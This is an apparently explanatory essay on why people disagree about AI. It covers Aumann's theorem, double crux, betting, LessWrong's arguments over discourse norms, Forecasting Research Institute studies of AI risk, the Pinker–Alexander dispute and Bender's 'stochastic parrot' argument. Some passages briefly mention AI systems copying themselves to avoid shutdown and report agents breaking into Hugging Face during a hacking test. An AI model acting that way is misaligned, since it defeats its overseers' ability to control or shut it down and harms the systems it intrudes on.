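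Two people can know each other's probability estimates and still disagree. A version of Aumann's counterexample uses four cards, numbered 1 to 4. A friend draws one, and Ana and Ben each estimate the chance that it is either the 1 or the 4. The friend tells Ana whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and tells Ben only whether it is the 4. Both know what kind of hint the other gets.

The card is the 1. Ana hears "low" and puts the probability at 1/2, while Ben hears "not the 4" and puts it at 1/3. Ana can work out Ben's number, because he would hear the same thing if the card were the 2. Ben can work out hers, because it would be 1/2 whether she heard "low" or "high". They know each other's numbers and still disagree. But as far as Ben knows, the card could be the 3, and in that case Ana wouldn't know his number.

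If they talk, the difference disappears. Ben says 1/3, which makes it common knowledge that the card isn't the 4. If Ana had heard "high", she would now know that the card was the 3 and drop her estimate to zero. She stays at 1/2, so Ben learns that the card is low and moves to 1/2 himself.

### Is disagreement dishonest?

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) argues against dismissing Aumann's theorem just because nobody meets its conditions exactly. Tyler Cowen and Hanson, both economists at George Mason University, thanked Yudkowsky for comments on the paper. It reviews work by economists who had weakened the conditions one at a time. If two people each think there is only a small chance that they misunderstood each other, their estimates can still differ only slightly. They can also have many biases, provided some part of each mind treats the rest as unreliable data and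 tries to correct for it. Scott Aaronson had shown that after exchanging about a thousand bits, which is less than two lines of ordinary text, two such reasoners have under a 10% chance of still being more than ten percentage points apart.

It is also easy to check whether real conversations look like this. If Ben has taken full account of what Ana just said, she shouldn't be able to predict whether his next number will be above or below hers. In practice she nearly always can. When she says 60%, everybody in the room knows he will give a lower number.

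The common prior is the one condition economists can't weaken. Two people with different priors can disagree forever without either making a mistake. Economists and philosophers dispute which differences in priors are rational, so Cowen and Hanson asked whether people live up to the standards they apply to others. They noted that human DNA is far too small to encode a separate opinion on everything people argue about, but it could encode a general belief that one reasons better than other people. Combined with the accidents of how each person first meets a topic, this belief would produce endless disagreements. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

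People object to this attitude when they see it in a judge or a manager. Cowen and Hanson therefore concluded that most disagreement is dishonest, meaning that people break a rule they hold others to, usually while deceiving themselves about it. They didn't exempt people who know the theory. They calculated that if only one person in ten thousand were honest in this sense, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations, about a thousand pairs of honest people should have met and stopped disagreeing on such topics. They knew of no such pairs, except possibly among cult members and fans.

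The charge is often fair, but "dishonest" is a harsh word for it. Ana may have real evidence that she is the better judge, such as a better Brier score on the same questions. The argument still partly applies to her, because Ben can see the score too and should move towards her. Different priors also matter unusually much for AI, because nobody has seen AGI arrive. After a thousand tosses of the coin, by contrast, almost any two people would give nearly the same answer whatever they had assumed at first. Aumann thought that people who respect each other and still disagree might be evidence against common priors, but he considered that evidence inconclusive because each might suspect the other of a systematic bias.

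*Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) describes people whose opinions grow further apart after they see the same evidence. Exchanging bare numbers doesn't help such people much. According to the LessWrong Wiki, except in prediction markets that work well, people can probably approximate Aumann's kind of agreement only through careful discussion. The wiki therefore treats better discussion as one of LessWrong's main purposes.

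### Looking for the crux

The best-known method for discussing disagreements is double crux, which the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches at its workshops. Duncan Sabien, who worked there, wrote the standard account. A crux for a belief is a second belief that the first depends on, so someone who gave up the second would also give up the first. A double crux is a statement that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them.

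Sabien lists four things that people need before they start. They have to be able to consider that they might be wrong, assume that the other person reached her beliefs through some sensible process, believe that the question has a true answer even if nobody can find it in practice, and be curious about the question, or at least about each other. Sabien distinguishes a strong version of the method, in which both people know it and agree to use it, from a weak version, in which only one does. Because an angry opponent who hears "let's talk about the underlying reasons for our beliefs" may suspect a trap, he advises the person using the weak version to explain first what would change her own mind.

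Suppose Ana thinks that language models will automate AI research by the end of 2030, and Ben doubts it. They first make the claim precise by borrowing Cotra's test, which counts AI research as automated if the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. Ana gives this about a 60% chance of happening by the deadline, and Ben gives it about 15%.

Next, each of them writes a list of cruxes without looking at the other's. Ana writes that models are learning to judge which experiments are worth running. Ben writes that they aren't, because their training rewards answers that a program can check, and no program can check whether a research idea is good. This looks like a double crux. They turn it into a testable statement, B: by the end of 2027, a panel that doesn't know who chose each project will rate the results of projects chosen by a model at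 least as highly as those of projects chosen by experienced researchers.

They find that they agree about what would follow. If B is true, both would give automation by 2030 a probability of 70%, and if it is false, both would give it 10%. Ana thinks B is 80% likely and Ben thinks it is 10% likely, which accounts for nearly the whole disagreement:

Ana: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 58%

Ben: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 16%

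Sabien's next step is to "resonate", or spend time imagining B turning out each way. Ben pictures himself reading in 2028 that the panel preferred the model's projects. He notices that he would still have doubts, because the company might not have enough chips to run all those projects. He would really say 40%, not 70%. They would still be 30 points apart if B came true, so they repeat the steps to look for a crux about chips.

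In the CFAR handbook's version of *Double Crux*, Sabien says people have succeeded once they accept the same if–then statements, even if they still disagree about B. An early reader complained that if B is true exactly when the original claim is true, B merely restates that claim and can't explain anything. But Ana and Ben both give some probability to automation without B and to B without automation, so B isn't quite a restatement for them. Even a restatement would be useful if it could be tested three years sooner than the original claim.

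### Does it add anything?

Sabien described the method as tentative and said in the handbook that nobody had formally studied it. Some of the first people to try it were unsure why it helped. One reader suspected that looking for a crux mattered less than giving people a goal other than winning, which gets them to think about the issue and listen to each other. If so, any reasonably friendly exercise might work about as well. Members of a Chicago meetup reported moderate success, but their conversations mostly drifted after the first fifteen-minute exercise. Another group tried to practise on organ donation, but they all supported it and couldn't convincingly imagine why someone would not.

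The method also directs people's attention to their existing beliefs. A commenter on the handbook had watched several rationalists use it on a dispute, and he compared them to people who knew no surgery judging whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They kept searching their own beliefs for something to test when they should have opened a textbook. Ana and Ben could waste an afternoon the same way, comparing intuitions about research judgement without looking up how well models currently choose between experiments.

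Sabien's argument for assuming good faith is also open to question. He compares judging people's sincerity to guessing the colours of marbles drawn from a bag in which 70% are black. Always guessing black is right 70% of the time, while randomly guessing black for 70% of draws and white for the rest is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). He concludes that if most people argue sincerely, we should assume by default that each of them does. This minimises the number of mistakes, but it is the best policy only if all mistakes are about equally harmful. Believing an executive who is hiding what his company's model can do may be much worse than briefly doubting an honest one. Sabien does allow exceptions when there is clear and specific evidence of bad faith.

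### Betting on it

A bet can work without good faith, as long as there is a way to make the loser pay. Suppose Ana gives an event a probability of 30% and Ben gives it 10%. Ben sells her a contract for 20 cents that pays a dollar if the event happens. Ana thinks the contract is worth 30 cents, so she expects to gain 10. Ben expects to pay out 10 cents on average, so he also expects to gain 10. They can't both be right, so each has a reason to check their estimate before agreeing to the bet. *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (Sabien, 2023) lists asking whether someone would bet a few dollars, and at what odds, among the polite ways to ask how sure they are.

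In a prediction market, many people trade contracts on whether something will happen, and the price serves as a shared probability. In *Aiming for Convergence Is Like Discouraging Betting* (2023), LessWrong writer Zack M. Davis explains how a trader moves that price. In the example, the market gives rain on Saturday an 85% chance, but a trader called Kimber thinks 80% would be right. A contract that pays a dollar if it stays dry costs 15 cents. She values it at 20 cents, so she buys, even though she still expects rain. She keeps buying until the market's chance of rain falls to 80% or her money runs out.

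Aumann's perfect reasoners would never bet against each other in this way, because Ana would take Ben's offer to sell as evidence and immediately lower her estimate. Davis defends betting for everyone else, arguing that it pushes people to commit to a particular number.

Bets about AI often fail for ordinary reasons, such as the long wait for a payout. If the contract pays out in 2040, Ana could instead put her 20 cents in savings at 5% interest and have about 40 cents after 14 years. That is more than the 30 cents she expects from the bet, so she won't buy the contract even though she thinks it is underpriced. The bettors could solve this by investing the stakes until the contract ends, but few people want to keep track of a small bet for that long.

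Another problem is deciding who won. Davis points out that there is no agreed way to settle a bet on most questions that interest intellectuals, such as how much Britain's coal contributed to the Industrial Revolution. Even for the Olympiad forecast, which looked clear, Christiano and Yudkowsky had different conditions about open-source software.

Finally, the winner of a bet about AI may have no use for the money. If Ana bets that AI will kill everyone and she is right, she can't collect. She and Ben can get round this by having him pay first. Say she puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 20% and he puts it at 1%. He gives her $100 now, and she repays an agreed sum in ten years if they are both alive. An ordinary loan at 5% a year would cost her $163. Ben needs about $165 to cover the 1% risk he sees of never being repaid, and Ana would agree to repay up to about $204, so any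 sum in between suits them both. But anyone short of cash might take the same terms without holding any view about AI. The arrangement also won't work well for someone who expects AI to make everybody so rich that a few hundred dollars won't matter.

### Stating the other side's view

Rationalists have two exercises for taking an opponent seriously. Steelmanning a view means making the best possible argument for it, the opposite of attacking a straw man. In an ideological Turing test, a person tries to state the view so well that those who hold it accept the statement as their own. The test is named after Alan Turing's, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by what each writes.

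Steelmanning is more useful for learning about the question and the ideological Turing test for learning about the other person, and people who confuse the two can end up refuting an argument that nobody made. If Ana wanted to steelman Ben's doubts about automated research, she might argue that export controls will cause a worldwide shortage of chips. That could be the best argument for his conclusion, and it might even change her mind, but if Ben has never thought about export controls, it wouldn't help her find out why he disagrees with her. To pass the ideological Turing test, she would have to say that models learn from tasks a program can check and so never learn what is worth working on, and Ben would have to confirm that this is what he thinks.

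For example, in November 2026 Alexander criticised a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters say that AI companies should stop building more powerful systems whatever their rivals do, and that employees who worry about extinction should quit. Mowshowitz, an ally of Alexander's, disagreed at length on his blog, but first gave a numbered list of Alexander's claims, labelled "my ITT summary of Scott". According to the list, Alexander thinks that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, that survival may then depend on careful people inside the companies, and that SURA would drive those people out. Mowshowitz then answered each point. He called the argument for preparing a fallback Alexander's strongest, partly agreed with several others, and flatly rejected the claim that rationalists had reached a consensus in favour of SURA.

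Only Alexander can decide whether Mowshowitz passed the test, but the label makes the summary easy to challenge, because Alexander can point to any line he wouldn't endorse. Mowshowitz still wrote that many of the claims in the post were poor by Alexander's own standards, and he named Alexander's description of how models acquire virtue as a candidate for the worst thing in it.

### Two votes for every comment

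LessWrong tries to separate quality from agreement by giving readers two votes on each comment. One vote is for whether the comment is a good contribution, and it affects how prominently the site displays the comment and how much "karma", or reputation, the writer has. The other is for whether the reader agrees, and it affects neither. A reader who expects AGI in 2028 can reward a careful argument for 2045 and still record that she thinks it is wrong.

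Separate votes for quality and agreement probably help, though they can't make readers impartial. People tend to think an argument is better when they like its conclusion, so they may vote the same way on both without noticing. A high quality score with a low agreement score is still a useful sign that a comment offers something to people who disagree with it.

### The quarrel over manners

In *Basics of Rationalist Discourse*, Sabien tried to write down the norms that good arguers on LessWrong already followed. He picked about a dozen people whose discussions he admired, including Yudkowsky, Habryka and Bensinger, and asked what they did more often than everyone else. His guidelines include separating observations from inferences, saying how confident one is, keeping at least two hypotheses in mind, and letting others withdraw a badly worded first attempt. He meant these as defaults, so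 someone may break one for a good reason but should be willing to explain it if asked.

Most of the guidelines were uncontroversial, but Davis objected to the fifth, which asks people to "aim for convergence on truth" and behave as if others are doing the same. He thought the words "for convergence" added nothing, or did harm. Traders make a market accurate by looking for wrong prices, and any agreement is a by-product. In the same way, a comment is worth writing when the discussion has missed something.

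Aumann's theorem supports Davis on this point. Perfect reasoners come to agree by reporting exactly what they think. If Ana had seen a head and announced 1/2 to be friendly, Ben would have concluded that she had seen as many tails as heads, and the information from her toss would have been lost.

Davis also doubted that it matters whether a critic is "collaborative". He said he could judge a counterargument on its merits, and that its tone made no difference to the logic. In the comments, he compared learning from a person's words to learning from a photograph, which nobody would give two more chances to demonstrate its good faith. He suspected that the fifth guideline was "an etiquette guideline masquerading as a rationality guideline". He worried that people would congratulate each other on being good truth-seekers while shutting out new arguments because the person making them wasn't charitable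 enough. He accepted that insults get in the way on most of the internet, but thought his own circles had the opposite problem.

Readers found a serious flaw in the comparison with markets. Someone with a weather model ten times as accurate as everyone else's would hide it, and might even praise the bad models, to keep winning money. A forum needs people to explain their reasoning. Davis agreed that this difference was important and that he hadn't dealt with it. Another reader said he lacked the skill Davis was relying on. He found it harder to judge arguments honestly when he felt the other person was hostile, so a norm of cooperation made him easier to persuade. This is probably the best case for Sabien's guideline. Tone doesn't affect whether an argument is valid, but it can affect whether a person takes it in, which isn't a problem for the perfect reasoners in the theorem.

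Another commenter thought the two men were really arguing about how hard it is for a large group to agree. Seven people can settle something in 21 one-to-one conversations, while 500 people would need 124,750. If attention is that scarce, each additional objection slows down everyone trying to reach a conclusion, even when the objection is sound. This helps explain why someone who badly wants the community to agree on important things might care more about manners than Davis does.

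Sabien replied that Davis had attacked a straw man and couldn't pass the ideological Turing test for the post he was criticising. He also rejected Davis's claim that disagreeing with people implies something is wrong with how they think, since they may just have seen different evidence. Davis answered that passing the test was desirable but too much to demand of everyone who wants to object. That seems right, because critics often find out what a writer meant only by getting it wrong and being corrected. But this leaves the correcting to the writer, which is tiring for anyone with many critics.

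Other members continued the argument in their own posts. *On “aiming for convergence on truth”* set out both positions and largely sided with Sabien. *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* offered a different list of norms, partly to find out how much members' ideas of the basics varied. One reader disliked having any such list presented as basic, and compared it to a sign with rules that someone had put up in a shared garden without asking. Davis defended himself again in *Reply to Duncan Sabien on Strawmanning*. A reader there recalled thinking that Davis had misunderstood Sabien, but admitted reading Sabien's accusation first.

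Davis and Sabien couldn't even agree on what the fifth guideline ruled out. Davis had imagined a person openly telling someone that he wasn't treating her as a partner, thought her arguments were bad, and wanted to refute them in public, partly to raise his own status at her expense. Davis assumed Sabien would object, but Sabien said the reply broke none of his guidelines, although it wasn't particularly nice. Davis then asked what the fifth guideline was for.

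## Do those rules settle disagreements about AI?

Davis and Sabien judged their rules mostly by arguing about them. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to a test in two studies. It recruited people with opposing views and had them argue for weeks. The participants weren't a sample of rationalists, and they argued about risk as well as capabilities. Whether AI will kill everyone depends partly on how capable it becomes, but also on the goals AI systems end up with and how governments respond.

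### Prizes for persuasion

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and 169 people took part. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or extinction risk in general. Each person first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in a team from the same group. The organisers next put superforecasters and experts in mixed teams, and finally showed each team another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage.

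Because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until then, the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. On the distant questions, they asked participants to predict what other forecasters would say and rewarded those who came close. Doing this well is hard without learning what the other side thinks, so the task is a bit like an ideological Turing test with numerical answers.

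The two groups still hardly changed their forecasts. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it a 0.38% chance, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reported "minimal convergence" over the four months, and the groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to combine into good shared predictions, but didn't.

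There are some ordinary explanations for this. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote afterwards that he hadn't noticed anyone with much expertise in machine learning. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people had used a language model. And a forecaster could win prize money by correctly predicting the other group's median without moving her own forecast towards it.

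### Who had been right by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall.

The experts did better on AI, though neither group did well. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the AI progress that happened, while superforecasters had given it 9.7%. The experts had given an AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, about the same as Christiano, while the superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

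A superforecaster who sees these results should move towards the experts' view of how fast AI improves. The results matter much less for forecasts of extinction, because a person can be wrong about maths contests and right that an AI wouldn't turn against its makers. The institute also found little sign that the people who did best on the near-term questions shared a view of long-run risk. People can use forecasting records to decide whom to trust about the next few years of AI, but on this evidence they can't yet do so for the end of the century.

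### Eight weeks on one question

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, in which 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it worked together to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were experts recommended by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. That put them fairly close to the rationalist community socially, but they weren't chosen to represent it.

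Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, exchanged written arguments and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the world's population below a million or its yearly output below a trillion dollars for at least a million years.

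The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In percentage points, the gap shrank by about a fifth. It looks more stubborn if one asks how much evidence it would take to close it:

(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.0012 / 0.9988) ≈ 208, or 7.7 bits

The gap between the sceptics and the concerned group was 8.4 bits at the start. The Olympiad gold medal was worth one bit, on a generous estimate, in the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. A sceptic would need nearly eight independent surprises of that size to reach the concerned group's final position.

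The participants also looked for cruxes by considering questions that would have answers by 2030 and estimating how much each answer would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI systems could copy themselves without help and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close the gap by about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points. In two months, the 22 participants found nothing nearly as good as Ana and Ben's invented crux, which accounted for almost all of the pair's disagreement.

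A double crux was hard to find partly because the two groups wanted to know different things. Concerned participants cared most about whether researchers would learn to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Sceptics cared more about whether anyone would develop new lethal technologies and whether an AI system would be seen trying to gain power.

The sceptics said they distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to demonstrations, and they have since had some. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. This is closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything they could have seen in 2023, though it isn't the same as agents copying themselves and evading shutdown. It would be worth asking the same 22 people for new numbers.

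### What they disagreed about after all that

The two groups gave similar forecasts of AI capabilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that somebody would develop very powerful AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They also gave fairly similar answers to a broader question about harm. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

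But they disagreed widely about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that an AI would need strong physical abilities to do that much damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people even after AI could do most intellectual work. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to warnings.

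The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that people had just misunderstood each other. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) also reported a disagreement about the burden of proof. Sceptics wanted strong evidence before predicting something that had never happened, while concerned participants thought that building machines more capable than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. An argument that sceptics considered too weak to support a prediction of doom could therefore seem to concerned participants like a good reason to worry.

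This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it is weak evidence about what would happen among people with milder views. It also had no comparison group that argued without structure, so it cannot show whether the structure helped. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025), the version published in *Risk Analysis*, describes the study in its subtitle as exploring the "limits" of adversarial collaboration. That seems fair, since the study did much more to explain the disagreement than to reduce it.

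### Two rival forecasts and one statement

People can also agree on a lot and still disagree on the main question. In April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* came out, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay comparing AI to electricity and the internet. They argued that even if AI methods improve quickly, businesses and institutions will take decades to reorganise around them, and that people can remain in control throughout.

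That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another author of *AI 2027*. They used the term "strong AGI" for AI of roughly the kind that *AI 2027* describes, which can do what people do across the board. They agreed that:

- AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future;
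- AI systems will probably soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, yet they may still fail regularly at mundane tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade;
- AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and its spread through the economy is generally good;
- nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, so these systems must not make important decisions or control critical systems;
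- governments should learn to track what AI companies are doing, with the help of audits and reporting rules, and should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which would be bad.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen still disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about how the next decade would go. The first three expected AI to transform the world within about ten years, with progress accelerating sharply once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual growth, like that from earlier inventions, and doubted that greater intelligence would bring as much power as the others thought, since people and institutions limit what any system can do. They therefore wanted governments to concentrate on making society resilient, and worried about policies that would keep AI in a few hands.

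In the first item on the list, both sides accepted an if–then statement about strong AGI, which Sabien would count as a success for double crux, but they gave very different probabilities to the "if". Both also expected high benchmark scores alongside silly mistakes, so seeing a year or two of that would give them almost no evidence about who was right. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same problem when they looked for something to bet on.

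METR's study of Anthropic may be more useful here. If AI is speeding up AI research, that is some evidence for the mechanism in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI spreads most easily in an AI company and will spread much more slowly in hospitals and law courts. They would then need to say how fast AI would have to spread to contradict their view.

The agreement on policy doesn't depend on settling these disagreements. A legislator deciding whether to require audits can act on the statement without knowing whose forecast is better.

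### The duel

The dispute between Pinker and Alexander went less smoothly. On 20 September 2026 Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous", and challenged him to defend his position in public. According to the podcaster Liron Shapira, the stakes were $5,000 against $1,000. The plan included an audience vote. Alexander had never debated in public and said he didn't consider public debate a rationalist value. But he thought Pinker had contributed to public discussion mainly by making or spreading personal attacks, such as the claims that people fear AI because they are male or can't be trusted because they live unconventionally.

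Pinker turned him down six days later, in an open letter in the online magazine *Quillette*. He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", arguing that they force a complicated subject into two positions, reward clever put-downs, and depend on who is in the audience. The inconclusive vote at Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2011 debate supports his view. Pinker also said he shared Alexander's respect for bets, but that people should bet on predictions they can verify.

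He apologised for any accidental offence, denied ever insulting Alexander, and said he admired him immensely. He still called most doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that makes paperclips out of people's bodies. He thought rationalists in particular should be able to tell an attack on an idea from an attack on a person.

Pinker also conceded that he had underestimated language models and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, IT之家 reported, citing an article in The Decoder. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously. He wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control, and thinks stories about extinction don't help with any of them.

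Alexander replied with an open letter of his own. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had proposed one only because California law didn't let him challenge Pinker to a duel. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", and wrote that it would be satisfying to read Pinker's sentences to him on stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each one. He promised to answer the arguments first and impugn Pinker's honour afterwards.

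Alexander was being uncharitable on purpose, and he gave reasons. He reviewed Pinker's statements about AI from 2019, 2022 and 2023, and argued that each time Pinker had doubted AI would get much smarter, and each time it did. A defender of Alexander could say that someone should stop being polite to a famous professor who can be wrong for seven years and still call his opponents preposterous. The dated quotations are specific, but they don't meet Sabien's exception for clear evidence of bad faith, because failed predictions are evidence of bad judgement, which a person can have in good faith. The charge that Pinker spread personal attacks is a better reason for anger, but Pinker disputes it.

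Pinker answered on 23 November with a long essay in *Quillette*. In its first part, headed "Really? Really?", he quoted the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He then said that Alexander hadn't given dates for extinction, but that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the authors' most likely year, though their medians were later. A reader could easily conclude that they expected everyone to die in 2027. In fact 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, and the passage Pinker quoted puts the killing in mid-2030. Any of the scenario's authors could have cleared this up quickly if he had shown them a draft.

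By this point the two men agreed more than their tone suggested. Robbins points out in her satire that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. She also picks out a disagreement that looks like a decent crux. Pinker thinks people are fairly safe because AI depends on chips and electricity that people produce, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. They could turn this into the kind of verifiable bet Pinker had asked for, such as one on how many power companies will let an AI system run the grid without human approval by 2030.

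Alexander's rudeness doesn't seem to have changed Pinker's mind about extinction. In Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast from 27 November, Pinker was still questioning where the estimates of doom come from. His concessions came after the blunt challenge on X but before the letter about honour. The challenge may have prompted them, though Pinker might have made the same concessions to anyone who asked.

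### What helps people agree

The largest move towards agreement in any of these cases came from changing the question. The concerned group's final estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics', but its estimate for a wider range of harms over a thousand years was only a third higher. Nobody had changed their mind, and the new question is of limited use to someone deciding what to do about AI this decade. But the answers showed that the disagreement wasn't due to sceptics thinking AI was harmless. The term "strong AGI" helped in a similar way in the joint statement, because its writers could agree on what strong AGI would do without first agreeing on when it would exist.

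The format of an exchange probably matters too. All five authors had to accept every sentence of the joint statement, so neither side could misdescribe the other. Pinker and Alexander wrote separately for their own readers, and each chose which of the other's sentences to quote. Trust also helps, but people who don't trust each other could still write something together if both have to sign it.

Predictions about the next few years help settle a disagreement when the two sides expect different things, as the superforecasters and experts did about AI benchmarks. They help much less when the sides disagree about how often the world changes sharply. Suppose Ben counts farming and industry as the only two sharp changes in the last 12,000 years. At that rate, the chance of another in the roughly 75 years before 2100 is about 1 in 80. Ana thinks only the period since the industrial revolution is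 relevant. She counts one sharp change in 300 years, so she puts the chance at 1 in 4.

They then see some evidence about AI, and agree that it is ten times as likely if a break is coming as it would be otherwise. Ben's odds go from 1:79 to 10:79, and Ana's go from 1:3 to 10:3:

Ben: 10 / 89 ≈ 11%

Ana: 10 / 13 ≈ 77%

They started about 24 percentage points apart and are now about 66 apart, even though they agreed about the evidence. Ana's choice of period is suspicious because it starts just early enough to include a break. Ben's is questionable too, because nobody was doing science for most of his 12,000 years. They would do better to argue about which period to use than to wait for the next benchmark.

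## Do language models understand language, or only predict the next word?

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objects to how people describe existing AI. She argues that language models handle the forms of words without any access to their meaning, which readers supply themselves. Rationalists have answered such arguments since 2019, at first by reasoning about what prediction requires and later with evidence from inside the models.

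### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, claimed that a system that learns only from form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". Form is whatever a reader can see on the page or a listener can hear. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M is the set of pairs that match an expression with the intent it conveys. Someone who says "Open the window" wants a window open, and her listener understands her if he infers that intent from the expression. Most intents concern something outside language, such as a window. A collection of text contains only the expressions, and adding more text doesn't supply the intents.

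They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

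The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it replies with the kind of praise B usually gave, and A takes it as praise for her catapult. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus, which has never encountered a bear or a stick, can't tell her anything useful.

Bender and Koller let the octopus be as intelligent as anyone likes, so pointing out that models are getting bigger doesn't answer their argument. The weak step is from "the text doesn't contain the meaning" to "nobody could work out the meaning from the text". The patterns in the islanders' messages depend partly on what is on the islands. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) recommends that undergraduates who study the original paper also engage with the natural counter-arguments, including one based on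 Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. After enough messages, the simplest way to predict the next one may be to assume that there are two places with trees, tides and animals, even if the octopus has no idea what a tree looks like.

Bender and Koller also predicted, incorrectly, that no pure language model could complete the sum "Three plus five equals". GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, couldn't do it when they tried. But GPT-3, which OpenAI had described a few weeks before their paper appeared, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing some examples.

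Bender and Koller's claim covered only systems that learn from text alone. They never ruled out that text combined with something else could teach meaning, and many current models also learn from images and from rewards for correct answers.

### The parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its famous name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Much of their paper is about other dangers, such as the energy used in training and the prejudices in internet text. On meaning, they used Bender and Koller's argument that a language model only stitches linguistic forms together. They added that its text isn't grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind.

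They also cited experiments. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao investigated why Google's model BERT scored 77% on a test of understanding arguments, only three points below the average untrained person. They found that BERT was relying heavily on whether words such as "not" appeared in an answer. When they added a version of each question in which the other answer was correct, so that these words no longer helped to predict the answer, BERT did about as well as chance.

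Bender, Gebru and colleagues also explained why people don't notice. When people read, they automatically guess what the writer believes and wants to tell them. They do the same with a model's output, and this guessing makes the text seem coherent.

Bender has not changed her mind. In El País' interview *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (February 2026), she said that language models manipulate only form. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (November 2026), she blamed companies for encouraging the illusion, for example by having chatbots call themselves "I".

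She and Margaret Mitchell, her co-author on the 2021 paper, both published new essays about the phrase in 2026. Mitchell's is called *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. The original definition covers a language model, whereas a product such as ChatGPT also includes search tools, filters and other software, so people who say "AI is a stochastic parrot" are applying the term more broadly than it was defined. Newspapers also misdescribe it. El País, for example, says that models repeat their training data, but a system that stitches linguistic forms together can produce sentences that nobody has written before.

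Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI, went through the passage sentence by sentence in October because he could no longer tell what people took it to mean. His own version is roughly that these systems produce fluent text without informed intention or accountability. He finds it hardest to accept the claim that they have no model of the reader, since companies spend a lot of effort adjusting their models to suit an imagined reader. In *on flocks*, he is less willing to use the parrot to describe systems in which several AI agents work together.

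Salvaggio's version is mostly about intention and responsibility, so it could be true almost regardless of what researchers find inside a model. The denial of "any model of the world" is easier to refute, because researchers can check it.

### What prediction requires

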